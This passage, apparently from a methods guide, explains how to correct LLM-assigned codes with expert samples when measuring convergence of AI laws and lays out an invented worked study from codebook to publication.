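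|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2023 | 57% | 9 | 6 | +3 points | 60% |
| B, 2023 | 29% | 3 | 12 | −9 points | 20% |
| A, 2026 | 55% | 15 | 10 | +5 points | 60% |
| B, 2026 | 35% | 5 | 20 | −15 points | 20% |

The gap is again 40 points in both years. But real samples vary, so the change in the gap has a 95 percent margin of error of about 16 points. If the researcher ignored the LLM and used only the expert's 400 codes, the margin would be about 17 points. The LLM's 4,000 codes therefore add almost no precision at these error rates. If the LLM made mistakes on only 5 percent of provisions, the margin would fall to about 8 points.

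Each country and year needs its own sample. If the researcher combined the 2026 samples, both countries would get the same average correction of −5 points. A's share would become 50 percent and B's 30 percent, and the false gap of 20 points would remain.

Design-based supervised learning extends this idea to regressions and more flexible samples. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, set it out as follows:

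1. An LLM codes every text.
2. Researchers draw a random sample in which each text has a known chance of selection above zero, and experts code it.
3. A statistical model learns to predict the experts' codes from the LLM's codes and other information, such as the country. Researchers train it on one part of the sample and use its predictions for another, so that no text helps to predict its own code.
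4. Researchers calculate an adjusted value for every text and use it in the analysis in place of the code.

The adjusted value is:

Ỹ = ĝ + (R/π)(Y − ĝ)

Here ĝ is the prediction, Y is the expert's code, π is the text's chance of selection, and R is 1 if the expert coded the text and 0 otherwise. Suppose ten provisions each have a prediction of 0.7 and a one-in-ten chance of selection. An expert codes one of them as binding (Y = 1). Its adjusted value is 0.7 + 10 × 0.3 = 3.7, while the other nine keep 0.7. The ten values add up to 10, so the one expert code counts for all ten provisions and the prediction cancels out. The method therefore doesn't need an LLM that is accurate, or equally accurate in every country.

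Provisions can have different chances of selection as long as researchers record those chances. For a rare code, such as loss of control over an AI system, they could give experts every provision that the LLM marked with that code and one in twenty of the rest. If the code applied to 2 percent of provisions, a simple random sample of 100 would contain no examples 13 percent of the time.

Egami and colleagues also simulated a regression using uncorrected codes that were 90 percent accurate. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. Uncorrected codes are safe only if their errors average out to zero within each group the study compares. Even random flips fail this condition, as they raised B's share by nine points in 2023.

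They also tested the method on 17 datasets with 100 expert labels each. On misinformation, the language model was 78 percent accurate, and its uncorrected estimate of the share of misinformation was off by nine points. The correction removed nearly all of that bias and gave a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. When the model was 61 percent accurate, the typical error after correction was 4.9 points, hardly better than the expert labels alone. The models in these tests are now very old, and a better one would make the corrected estimates more precise.

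Both methods fail if experts check only convenient or difficult texts. Passages chosen for review because several models coded them differently contain more errors than usual, so a correction based on them will be wrong unless researchers know each passage's chance of selection. Song and colleagues also warn against using the same labels to train a model and to correct it, which made the confidence intervals too narrow in their analysis of house prices. A researcher who rewrites a prompt until the model's codes match the experts' on 100 provisions likewise needs a fresh sample to measure the model's errors.

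### When the reference labels are wrong

These methods adjust the LLM's coding towards the experts' coding, including the experts' mistakes. If experts make random mistakes on 10 percent of provisions in both years, the corrected gap between A and B will be 32 points instead of 40. This error understates the difference in both years but does not create convergence. If the experts' error rate falls to 2 percent in 2026, the corrected gap will grow from 32 to 38 points and the countries will appear to diverge.

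Adding a second coder may not help, because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult texts. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated 50,000 texts and two fallible coders. They estimated how strongly a code depended on another variable, which is also what a gap between countries measures. The true slope was 1, but methods that treated labels from the LLM, one coder or both coders combined as correct gave slopes between about 0.15 and 0.59, and none of the 95 percent confidence intervals from these methods contained the true value.

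Their correction has two stages. An expert decides the codes for a random part of the sample, and researchers use those decisions to correct the other human labels. They then use the corrected labels to correct for the LLM's errors. The confidence intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time. The expert can concentrate on texts on which the coders disagreed, but must also check some on which they agreed, because otherwise mistakes the coders share will go undetected. In two of the three simulated scenarios, coders labelled about 5,000 texts and the expert decided about 1,250, far more than most studies of AI law could manage. The method also assumes that the expert's decisions are correct.

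### Few documents per country

A country may have only a handful of AI laws, with a hundred relevant provisions between them. An expert who codes a large random sample of those provisions has already done most of the work, and coding the rest would remove the sampling error. At this scale, correcting an LLM's codes makes little sense, and they are more useful for finding provisions the expert overlooked.

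Corrections are more attractive for large collections of guidance and strategies, but they are still unreliable when there are few expert labels. PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, gives the LLM's codes less weight when they match the experts' poorly. With many expert labels, it should never do worse than using those labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu et al., 2025) shows that this guarantee fails with few labels, because researchers need those same labels to judge how good the LLM is.

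For LLM codes to improve on the expert codes alone, the correlation between the two must exceed 1/√(n − 2) if the data follow a bell curve, where n is the number of expert labels. If researchers split the sample to avoid bias, it must exceed 1/√(n/2 − 2). With ten labels, these minimums are 0.35 and 0.58. The correlation for B in 2026 would be about 0.42, so the split version would probably do worse than the ten expert codes alone. These minimums are only a rough guide, because yes-or-no codes do not follow a bell curve. In Mani and colleagues' example with yes-or-no codes, no method was best across the plausible range of model accuracy with 20 labels, but PPI++ was best across the whole range with 50.

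Provisions in the same law also depend on the same definitions. An LLM that misunderstands who counts as a "developer" may miscode every provision that uses the word, so 50 provisions from one law can contain much less information about the LLM's errors than 50 from different laws. Standard formulas treat the provisions as independent, so they would give a margin of error that is too small.

Researchers can borrow information from other countries, but then they have to assume that the LLM makes similar mistakes in all of them. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) notes that such methods usually give more precise estimates but can be biased if the assumption is wrong. Its own method uses all the groups (here, countries) to learn how the LLM's answers relate to the correct ones, then uses each group's own labels to correct that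 group's estimate.

No method avoids a trade-off between precision and bias. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, found this trade-off when they compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on samples of realistic size. A study with few labels is also likely to miss real changes. Baumann and colleagues found that corrections reduced false findings but missed more true ones.

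### Provisions with no single correct code

All of these corrections assume that every provision has one correct code. Some do not, such as a duty to "endeavour" to test a model where no court has decided what that requires. For such cases, Nakamura and colleagues suggest a range that covers both readings, which they call ambiguity-aware bounds.

Suppose experts find that 10 percent of each country's provisions could be either:

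| | Clearly binding | Ambiguous | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 10% | 55–65% |
| B | 15% | 10% | 15–25% |

The gap is at least 55 − 25 = 30 points and at most 65 − 15 = 50 points. When researchers use disagreement between LLMs to estimate how many provisions are ambiguous, they can also use the random sample that experts check to correct for the LLM's mistakes on the clear provisions.

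The range will be too narrow if experts overlook ambiguous provisions, so Nakamura and colleagues advise them to mark a provision as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a reasonable alternative. If many provisions are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful. The range also needs its own margin of error when it is estimated from a sample.

Even modest ambiguity can matter. Nakamura and colleagues re-examined a study of which countries present climate change as a security threat in United Nations speeches. They reviewed 200 of 4,525 passages and judged 24 ambiguous. The uncorrected LLM codes and design-based supervised learning both gave much more precise estimates than the bounds did, but different reasonable readings of the ambiguous passages could reverse the sign of an estimated relationship.

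Researchers can often narrow the range of convergence estimates by reading unchanged wording the same way in both years. If they allowed any reading in either year, the gap between A and B could appear to fall from 50 points in 2023 to 30 in 2026 with no change in the law. If they keep the same reading of each ambiguous provision, the measured change is zero, whichever reading is right. Only provisions that were added, amended or interpreted by a court between the two years then add to the uncertainty about whether the countries converged.

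## How would a sound study be run, from codebook to published result?

Suppose a team wants to know whether the legal duties of companies that develop the most capable AI models became more alike between 2023 and 2026. It compares the European Union, California, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea. The counts and results in this example are invented. Much of the method comes from public health research, where scholars have long coded laws to find out, for instance, whether restrictions on teenage drivers prevent crashes.

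### A claim that can fail

The team lists 12 possible duties, such as testing a model before release and reporting safety incidents. Five jurisdictions form ten pairs, so checking each pair for each duty takes 120 comparisons. The claim is that the share of comparisons in which both jurisdictions have the duty rose by at least 10 percentage points between 30 September 2023 and 30 September 2026.

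Some provisions will remain ambiguous, so the team plans to calculate the lowest and highest rise that reasonable readings allow. The result supports the claim if the lowest rise is at least 10 points, refutes it if the highest is below 10, and otherwise leaves the question open. The team posts these rules in a public registry before coding starts.

A result might look like this:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
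|---|---|---|
| Duties that exactly two jurisdictions have | 5 | 0 |
| Duties that exactly three jurisdictions have | 0 | 9 |
| Duties that no jurisdiction has | 7 | 3 |
| Matches, counting shared duties only | 5 of 120 (4%) | 27 of 120 (23%) |
| Matches, counting shared absences too | 90 of 120 (75%) | 66 of 120 (55%) |

The 18-point rise supports the claim, but similarity falls by 20 points if the team also counts the absence of a duty in both jurisdictions as a match. The team can therefore report that the jurisdictions came to share more duties, but not that their regimes grew more alike on every measure.

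A duty counts from the day developers must comply with it. In *Measuring Statutory Law and Regulations for Empirical Research*, Anderson, Thomas and colleagues (2023) write that this date is usually best for studying a law's effects, while the date of passage may suit research on what legislatures choose. The study team uses the date of passage for a second calculation.

### The documents and their versions

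Two researchers search separately for each jurisdiction's relevant laws and compare their lists. The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Quality Control Research* (2022), a set of training slides, recommends duplicating every search until the lists differ by less than 5 percent and then duplicating a fifth of the remaining searches. If the researchers find 100 laws in total and 96 are on both lists, the difference is 4 percent. The slides apply full duplication to the first ten jurisdictions, so a study of five should duplicate every search.

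The search has to cover general laws as well as AI laws. Anderson and colleagues give the example of syringe exchange programmes, which are legal in some American states only because no law forbids them. A researcher who collected only laws that authorise these programmes would misclassify those states. The AGORA archive excludes general laws by design, so researchers can use it to check their list of laws but not to build it. Asking officials is also risky. Anderson and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which more than half of some kinds of data from surveys of agency staff were wrong.

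For each law, the team saves the official text in the original language and records the retrieval date. The Emerging Technology Observatory warns that AGORA's copies are unofficial and may be out of date. Coders code each amended version separately, as the Center for Public Health Law Research's *Module 5* teaches for studies over time. In this example, the collection contains 6,000 provisions, 600 for each jurisdiction at each date.

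### One complete codebook entry

Thresholds differ between laws, so every question is about the same imaginary company, the reference developer. It has used 10²⁷ computing operations to train a general-purpose model, earns $1 billion a year and offers the model to the public in all five jurisdictions.

Halterman and Keith recommend a fixed layout that both people and language models can use, with a label, a short definition, clarifications and examples. An entry for incident reporting could read:

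| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Label | REPORT_INCIDENT |
| Question | Does this provision require the reference developer to tell a public authority about individual safety incidents? |
| Definition | A safety incident is an event in which the model's behaviour caused death, injury or serious damage, or in which the developer lost control of the model. |
| Include | Duties with a fixed deadline or a general one, such as "without undue delay". Duties in general law that would cover such an event. |
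| Exclude | Voluntary reporting. Reports only to customers. Yearly summaries without individual incidents. Reports of illegal content. Reports of cyberattacks, which have their own code. |
| Borderline case | A developer must monitor incidents and send a ministry the results of its safety measures. Answer "no" unless the results must describe individual incidents, and add a comment. |
| Example | Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to report serious incidents to the AI Office. |
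| Counterexample | "The ministry shall publish a report on AI incidents each year." This binds the ministry, not the developer. |
| Answers | Yes, no, not sure |
| If yes, record | Trigger, recipient, deadline, penalty, the date from which the developer must comply, and the articles that contain definitions and exceptions |

Coders may read the rest of the law before answering. The "not sure" answer comes from Anderson and colleagues, who recommend that the whole team regularly review the cases where coders choose it. They also say each question should concern a single feature. Asking only whether an American state bans alcohol purchases by minors can't capture the law in New York and Delaware, which prohibit minors from obtaining alcohol by making a false statement but not from buying it.

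Anderson and colleagues want coding questions to eliminate human judgment as far as possible, while Nakamura and colleagues warn that mechanical rules usually gain reliability by giving up validity. The codebook entry is a compromise between these positions. Coders can see whether a provision names an authority, but they have to judge whether a general product-safety duty would cover a model that its developer can no longer control.

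### Pilot, revise, then freeze

Three coders apply the draft codebook to 150 provisions from all five jurisdictions, discuss their disagreements and revise its entries. They then code 150 different provisions, because they would remember their decisions about the first set.

Testing a revised codebook on new texts makes its agreement scores hard to compare with the earlier version's. Webb, McColley and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Assessment of Undergraduate Reflective Practice*, tested one version of a codebook on 92 student responses and the next on 44 others. They point out that a code can be common in one group of texts and rare in another, which changes the agreement statistics. A higher alpha in the second pilot could therefore mean that the codebook improved or that the texts were easier. To find out which, the team could have two groups of new coders code the second set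 of texts, each group using a different version of the codebook.

After the last pilot, the team freezes the codebook, gives it a version number and publishes it. If anyone changes an entry later, coders must apply the new wording to every text, including those from 2023.

Guidance differs on when agreement is good enough to stop revising. The Center's slides allow differences of up to 5 percent, while Anderson and colleagues worry about anything above 1 or 2 percent. Neither threshold is adequate for rare codes, because coders can agree almost perfectly on them and still miss the provisions that matter.

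### How many positive cases the test needs

Two coders now code a fresh sample without seeing each other's answers or, where possible, the year of the text. For each code, the team wants to know how often the second coder also says "yes" when the first does. If the true figure is p and the acceptable margin of error is d, the number of "yes" cases needed for a 95 percent interval is about:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

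With p at 80 percent, the numbers are:

| Margin of error | "Yes" cases | Random sample if the code applies to 20% | Random sample if it applies to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±15 points | 28 | 140 | 1,400 |
| ±10 points | 62 | 310 | 3,100 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 1,230 | 12,300 |

The last figure is more than twice the size of the whole collection.

This calculation starts from the precision the team wants, as does AgreeStat's *Sample Size Calculations*, an appendix on Gwet's AC1 and similar statistics. Krippendorff instead calculates how many codings are needed to show that alpha exceeds a chosen minimum. ATLAS.ti's manual gives 139 codings for a minimum of 0.80 with two coders and four equally common codes. The same formula gives about 1,370 for a code that applies to 2 percent of provisions. The team prefers to start from precision because a margin of error is useful even when a code's alpha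 falls short of the minimum.

With random sampling alone, coders would spend most of their time on irrelevant provisions. Suppose incident reporting appears in 120 of the 6,000 provisions, and a broad keyword search returns 300 provisions that include 110 of them. Both coders code all 300, plus 50 chosen at random from the remaining provisions for each jurisdiction in each year. That makes 800 provisions, 500 of them from outside the search results.

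The random part gives a rough estimate of what the search missed. If the coders find no reporting duty among the 500 provisions, the rest of the collection could still contain as many as 32, at 95 percent confidence. If they coded 2,000 of these provisions and found none, that upper limit would fall to 6.

The 120 cases also include only 12 for each jurisdiction and year. If the second coder confirms 9 of 12, the 95 percent interval runs from 47 to 91 percent. The team should publish such results as counts, because percentages would make them look more precise than they are.

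The study should also publish more than one agreement statistic for each code. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts about OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, does this for ten codes. Average agreement was 94.9 percent and AC1 was 0.93, but alpha was about 0.51. The researchers preferred AC1 because many of their codes were rare. Readers who disagree with that choice can use the other figures, including how often the coders agreed on "yes".

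Near the end of a project, the Center for Public Health Law Research asks a newcomer to code 20 percent of the records, to catch habits that the project's coders share.

### Separating coders, languages and countries

To tell strict laws from strict coders, the team gives each coder two jurisdictions, so that every jurisdiction has two coders and all five are linked:

| Coder | Jurisdictions | Language of the texts |
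|---|---|---|
| 1 | EU, California | English |
| 2 | California, United Kingdom | English |
| 3 | United Kingdom, South Korea | English, Korean |
| 4 | South Korea, China | Korean, English translation |
| 5 | China, EU | Chinese, English |

Each coder reads the 2023 and 2026 texts in random order, so if coders become more lenient as they work, the change should affect both years about equally.

V-Dem, a project that asks experts to rate countries' political institutions, uses similar links. About 600 of its experts, or 12 percent, are "bridge coders", who rate 2.5 countries on average. V-Dem also asks experts to rate short descriptions of imaginary cases to check whether different experts apply the same standards.

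The team can apply this idea by writing 100 imaginary provisions in English for all five coders to code. If coder 3 calls 40 of them binding and coder 5 calls 50 binding, a ten-point gap between the Korean laws that coder 3 read and the Chinese laws that coder 5 read may come entirely from the coders. V-Dem uses a statistical model to adjust for such differences. With only five coders, the team could simply re-estimate convergence, leaving out each coder in turn.

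Coders 4 and 5 may also disagree about a Chinese law because one read a translation. To measure the effect of translation separately, bilingual coders code 100 Korean and 100 Chinese provisions in the original and in translation, a month apart, with half of them starting with the translation. Suppose they code 30 of the Korean provisions as binding in the original and 38 in translation, because 10 changed to binding and 2 changed the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4 percent of the time. The team would then use the codes from the original texts and treat those from the translations as a check.

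### Admitting language models

The team uses LLM coders only after this test, mainly to find provisions that people missed. It chooses three models from different companies and gives them the frozen codebook. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (2026) takes a similar approach to scoring party manifestos for the 2024 European elections. It uses a panel of dated model versions with a fixed prompt, and treats disagreement between models as a sign that a manifesto is hard to read.

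The exact version matters because a general name such as "gpt-4o" can point to a new model after an update. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025), a catalogue of common programming faults, recommends dated names such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" instead. But a company can withdraw a dated version. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the 15 models it had originally named were no longer available. Four had disappeared only a month after the measurements.

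At least one of the three models should therefore have public weights, so the team can keep a copy. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) argues that such models should be central to social science. Halterman and Keith used them, but accept that other researchers may choose larger closed models for accuracy. Using both kinds lets the team compare the results.

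Prompts need the same variety. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, found that small choices of wording or model could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend deciding in advance how many prompts, models and repeated runs to use. With three models, three prompts and two runs, the team codes every provision 18 times, which takes 108,000 requests if each request covers all 12 duties. It calculates the convergence result separately for each combination.

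The team holds out the 800 provisions from the agreement test. It adjusts prompts on the pilot provisions, and nobody looks at the models' results on the held-out provisions until the prompts are final. The team reports accuracy separately for Korean and Chinese. When Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on coding with language models, about three-quarters had used only English texts. The team drops any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, a rule that Nakamura and colleagues suggest.

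People then code the following provisions without seeing the models' answers:

- every provision that any model marks with a rare code
- every provision on which the models disagree
- a random 5 percent of the rest.

If the first two rules cover 800 provisions, the third adds 260, and people read 1,060 of the 6,000. Only the random sample can reveal mistakes that all the models make.

When a person and a model code a provision differently, Nakamura and colleagues give both answers to a lawyer who doesn't know which came from the person. The lawyer can choose either one or mark the provision as ambiguous. Many researchers instead let the human code prevail, a practice Nakamura and colleagues object to.

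If the team adds texts from 2027 and one model is no longer available, its replacement has to code all the texts from 2023 onwards. The team also runs the saved open model on the new texts. If the replacement's codes and the open model's codes show different trends, the change of model may be the cause.

### Checks beyond agreement

Anderson and colleagues advise against asking coders to judge how strict a law is, because such judgments can make otherwise reliable coding unreliable. Coders should record the law's features, and researchers should combine them afterwards. Lawyers' judgments are still useful as an outside check. Five lawyers who had no part in the coding read descriptions of the ten regimes, one for each jurisdiction and date, with the names removed. The lawyers rank the regimes by strictness, and the team compares their average ranking with the number of binding duties in each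 regime. With ten regimes, a rank correlation below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance.

Convergence means that the distance between jurisdictions shrinks, and a ranking can't confirm that. The team therefore also shows the lawyers two jurisdictions' rules at both dates, in random order, and asks at which date the rules were more alike. Some lawyers will recognise the EU's rules even when they are unnamed, and they should say when they do.

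Another check uses texts for which the team already knows the right result:

| Texts | Correct result |
|---|---|
| The official English and German versions of one EU law | No difference |
| A law before and after someone splits an article in two without changing its duties | No difference |
| Article 4 of the AI Act before and after the 2026 amendment | A weaker duty concerning staff knowledge of AI |
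| Copies of 20 provisions in which "shall" has become "may" | Binding duties become voluntary |
| Laws that did not change between 2023 and 2026, coded separately for each date | No convergence |

The last row is the most informative for this study. If coders find that unchanged laws converged by 6 points, about a third of the 18-point rise could be the same kind of error.

A measure can pass all these tests and still leave out part of the concept. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a score for a law's "strength" that includes fines and prison terms but not how quickly punishment follows. The team's count of duties similarly omits how closely regulators supervise developers.

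### When a code fails

The team decides in advance that a code fails if coders confirm each other's "yes" answers less than 70 percent of the time. This threshold is a convention, so the team also follows Grimmer and colleagues in reporting how the remaining errors could affect codes that pass.

| Cause of failure | Response | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Coders confuse two duties whose difference doesn't matter to the claim | Merge the codes | Different rules may look the same |
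| The codebook is unclear | Redefine the code, test it on new provisions and recode every text | Coders may agree on a worse definition |
| Coders can't recognise the duty even with clear rules | Drop the code from the main result | The choice of codes may create the finding |
| Lawyers themselves disagree about what the law requires | Report bounds | The range may be too wide to answer the question |

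Merging codes can easily make jurisdictions look more similar than they are. Suppose two jurisdictions require developers to publish safety plans and two others require them to publish test results. Separate codes produce two matching pairs of jurisdictions, one for each duty. A single "publication" code produces six matching pairs, because all four jurisdictions appear to share a duty.

Dropping codes can have a similar effect. If the team dropped the three duties that no jurisdiction had adopted in either 2023 or 2026, the number of possible matches would fall from 120 to 90. The 5 matches in 2023 would then be 6 percent of the total and the 27 in 2026 would be 30 percent, so the rise would be 24 percentage points instead of 18. The team should therefore decide how to handle failed codes before calculating convergence, and publish the result with and without each one.

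To calculate bounds, suppose two of the nine duties that three jurisdictions clearly had in 2026 might also exist in a fourth. If both do, each adds three matches, bringing the total to 33. The rise is then between 18 and 23 points, and the claim holds at both bounds.

### What to publish

*Creating Legal Data for Public Health Monitoring and Evaluation*, from the Center for Public Health Law Research, describes an expert panel that reached high agreement on a set of standards for coding laws. The choice of reliability statistic is more contentious. After Matthew Lombard and colleagues surveyed 200 content analyses in 2002 and proposed reporting guidelines, Krippendorff replied in *Reliability in Content Analysis* that many misconceptions about these statistics were circulating. Publishing the raw codes lets readers calculate whichever statistic they trust.

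For the language models, the team can use GUIDE-LLM, a checklist with 14 core items that Feuerriegel and colleagues published in 2026. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reproduces its instructions, which tell researchers to complete the relevant sections separately for models used for different purposes. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) adds that researchers should summarise the other models, prompts and settings they seriously tried. The full package would contain:

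- the registered claim, the result that would refute it, and every later departure from the plan
- the list of documents, with official texts, versions, retrieval dates and legal dates
- every version of the codebook and the date of the freeze
- each coder's original answers before discussion, with the language of the text
- for each code, the number of "yes" cases, the full table of agreements and disagreements, and alpha with its interval, for each jurisdiction and year where numbers allow
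- each model's exact version, access dates, settings, prompts and unedited answers
- the results of the tests on unchanged, copied and amended laws
- the convergence result under both treatments of shared absences, both kinds of date, every combination of model and prompt, and all reasonable readings of the ambiguous provisions.
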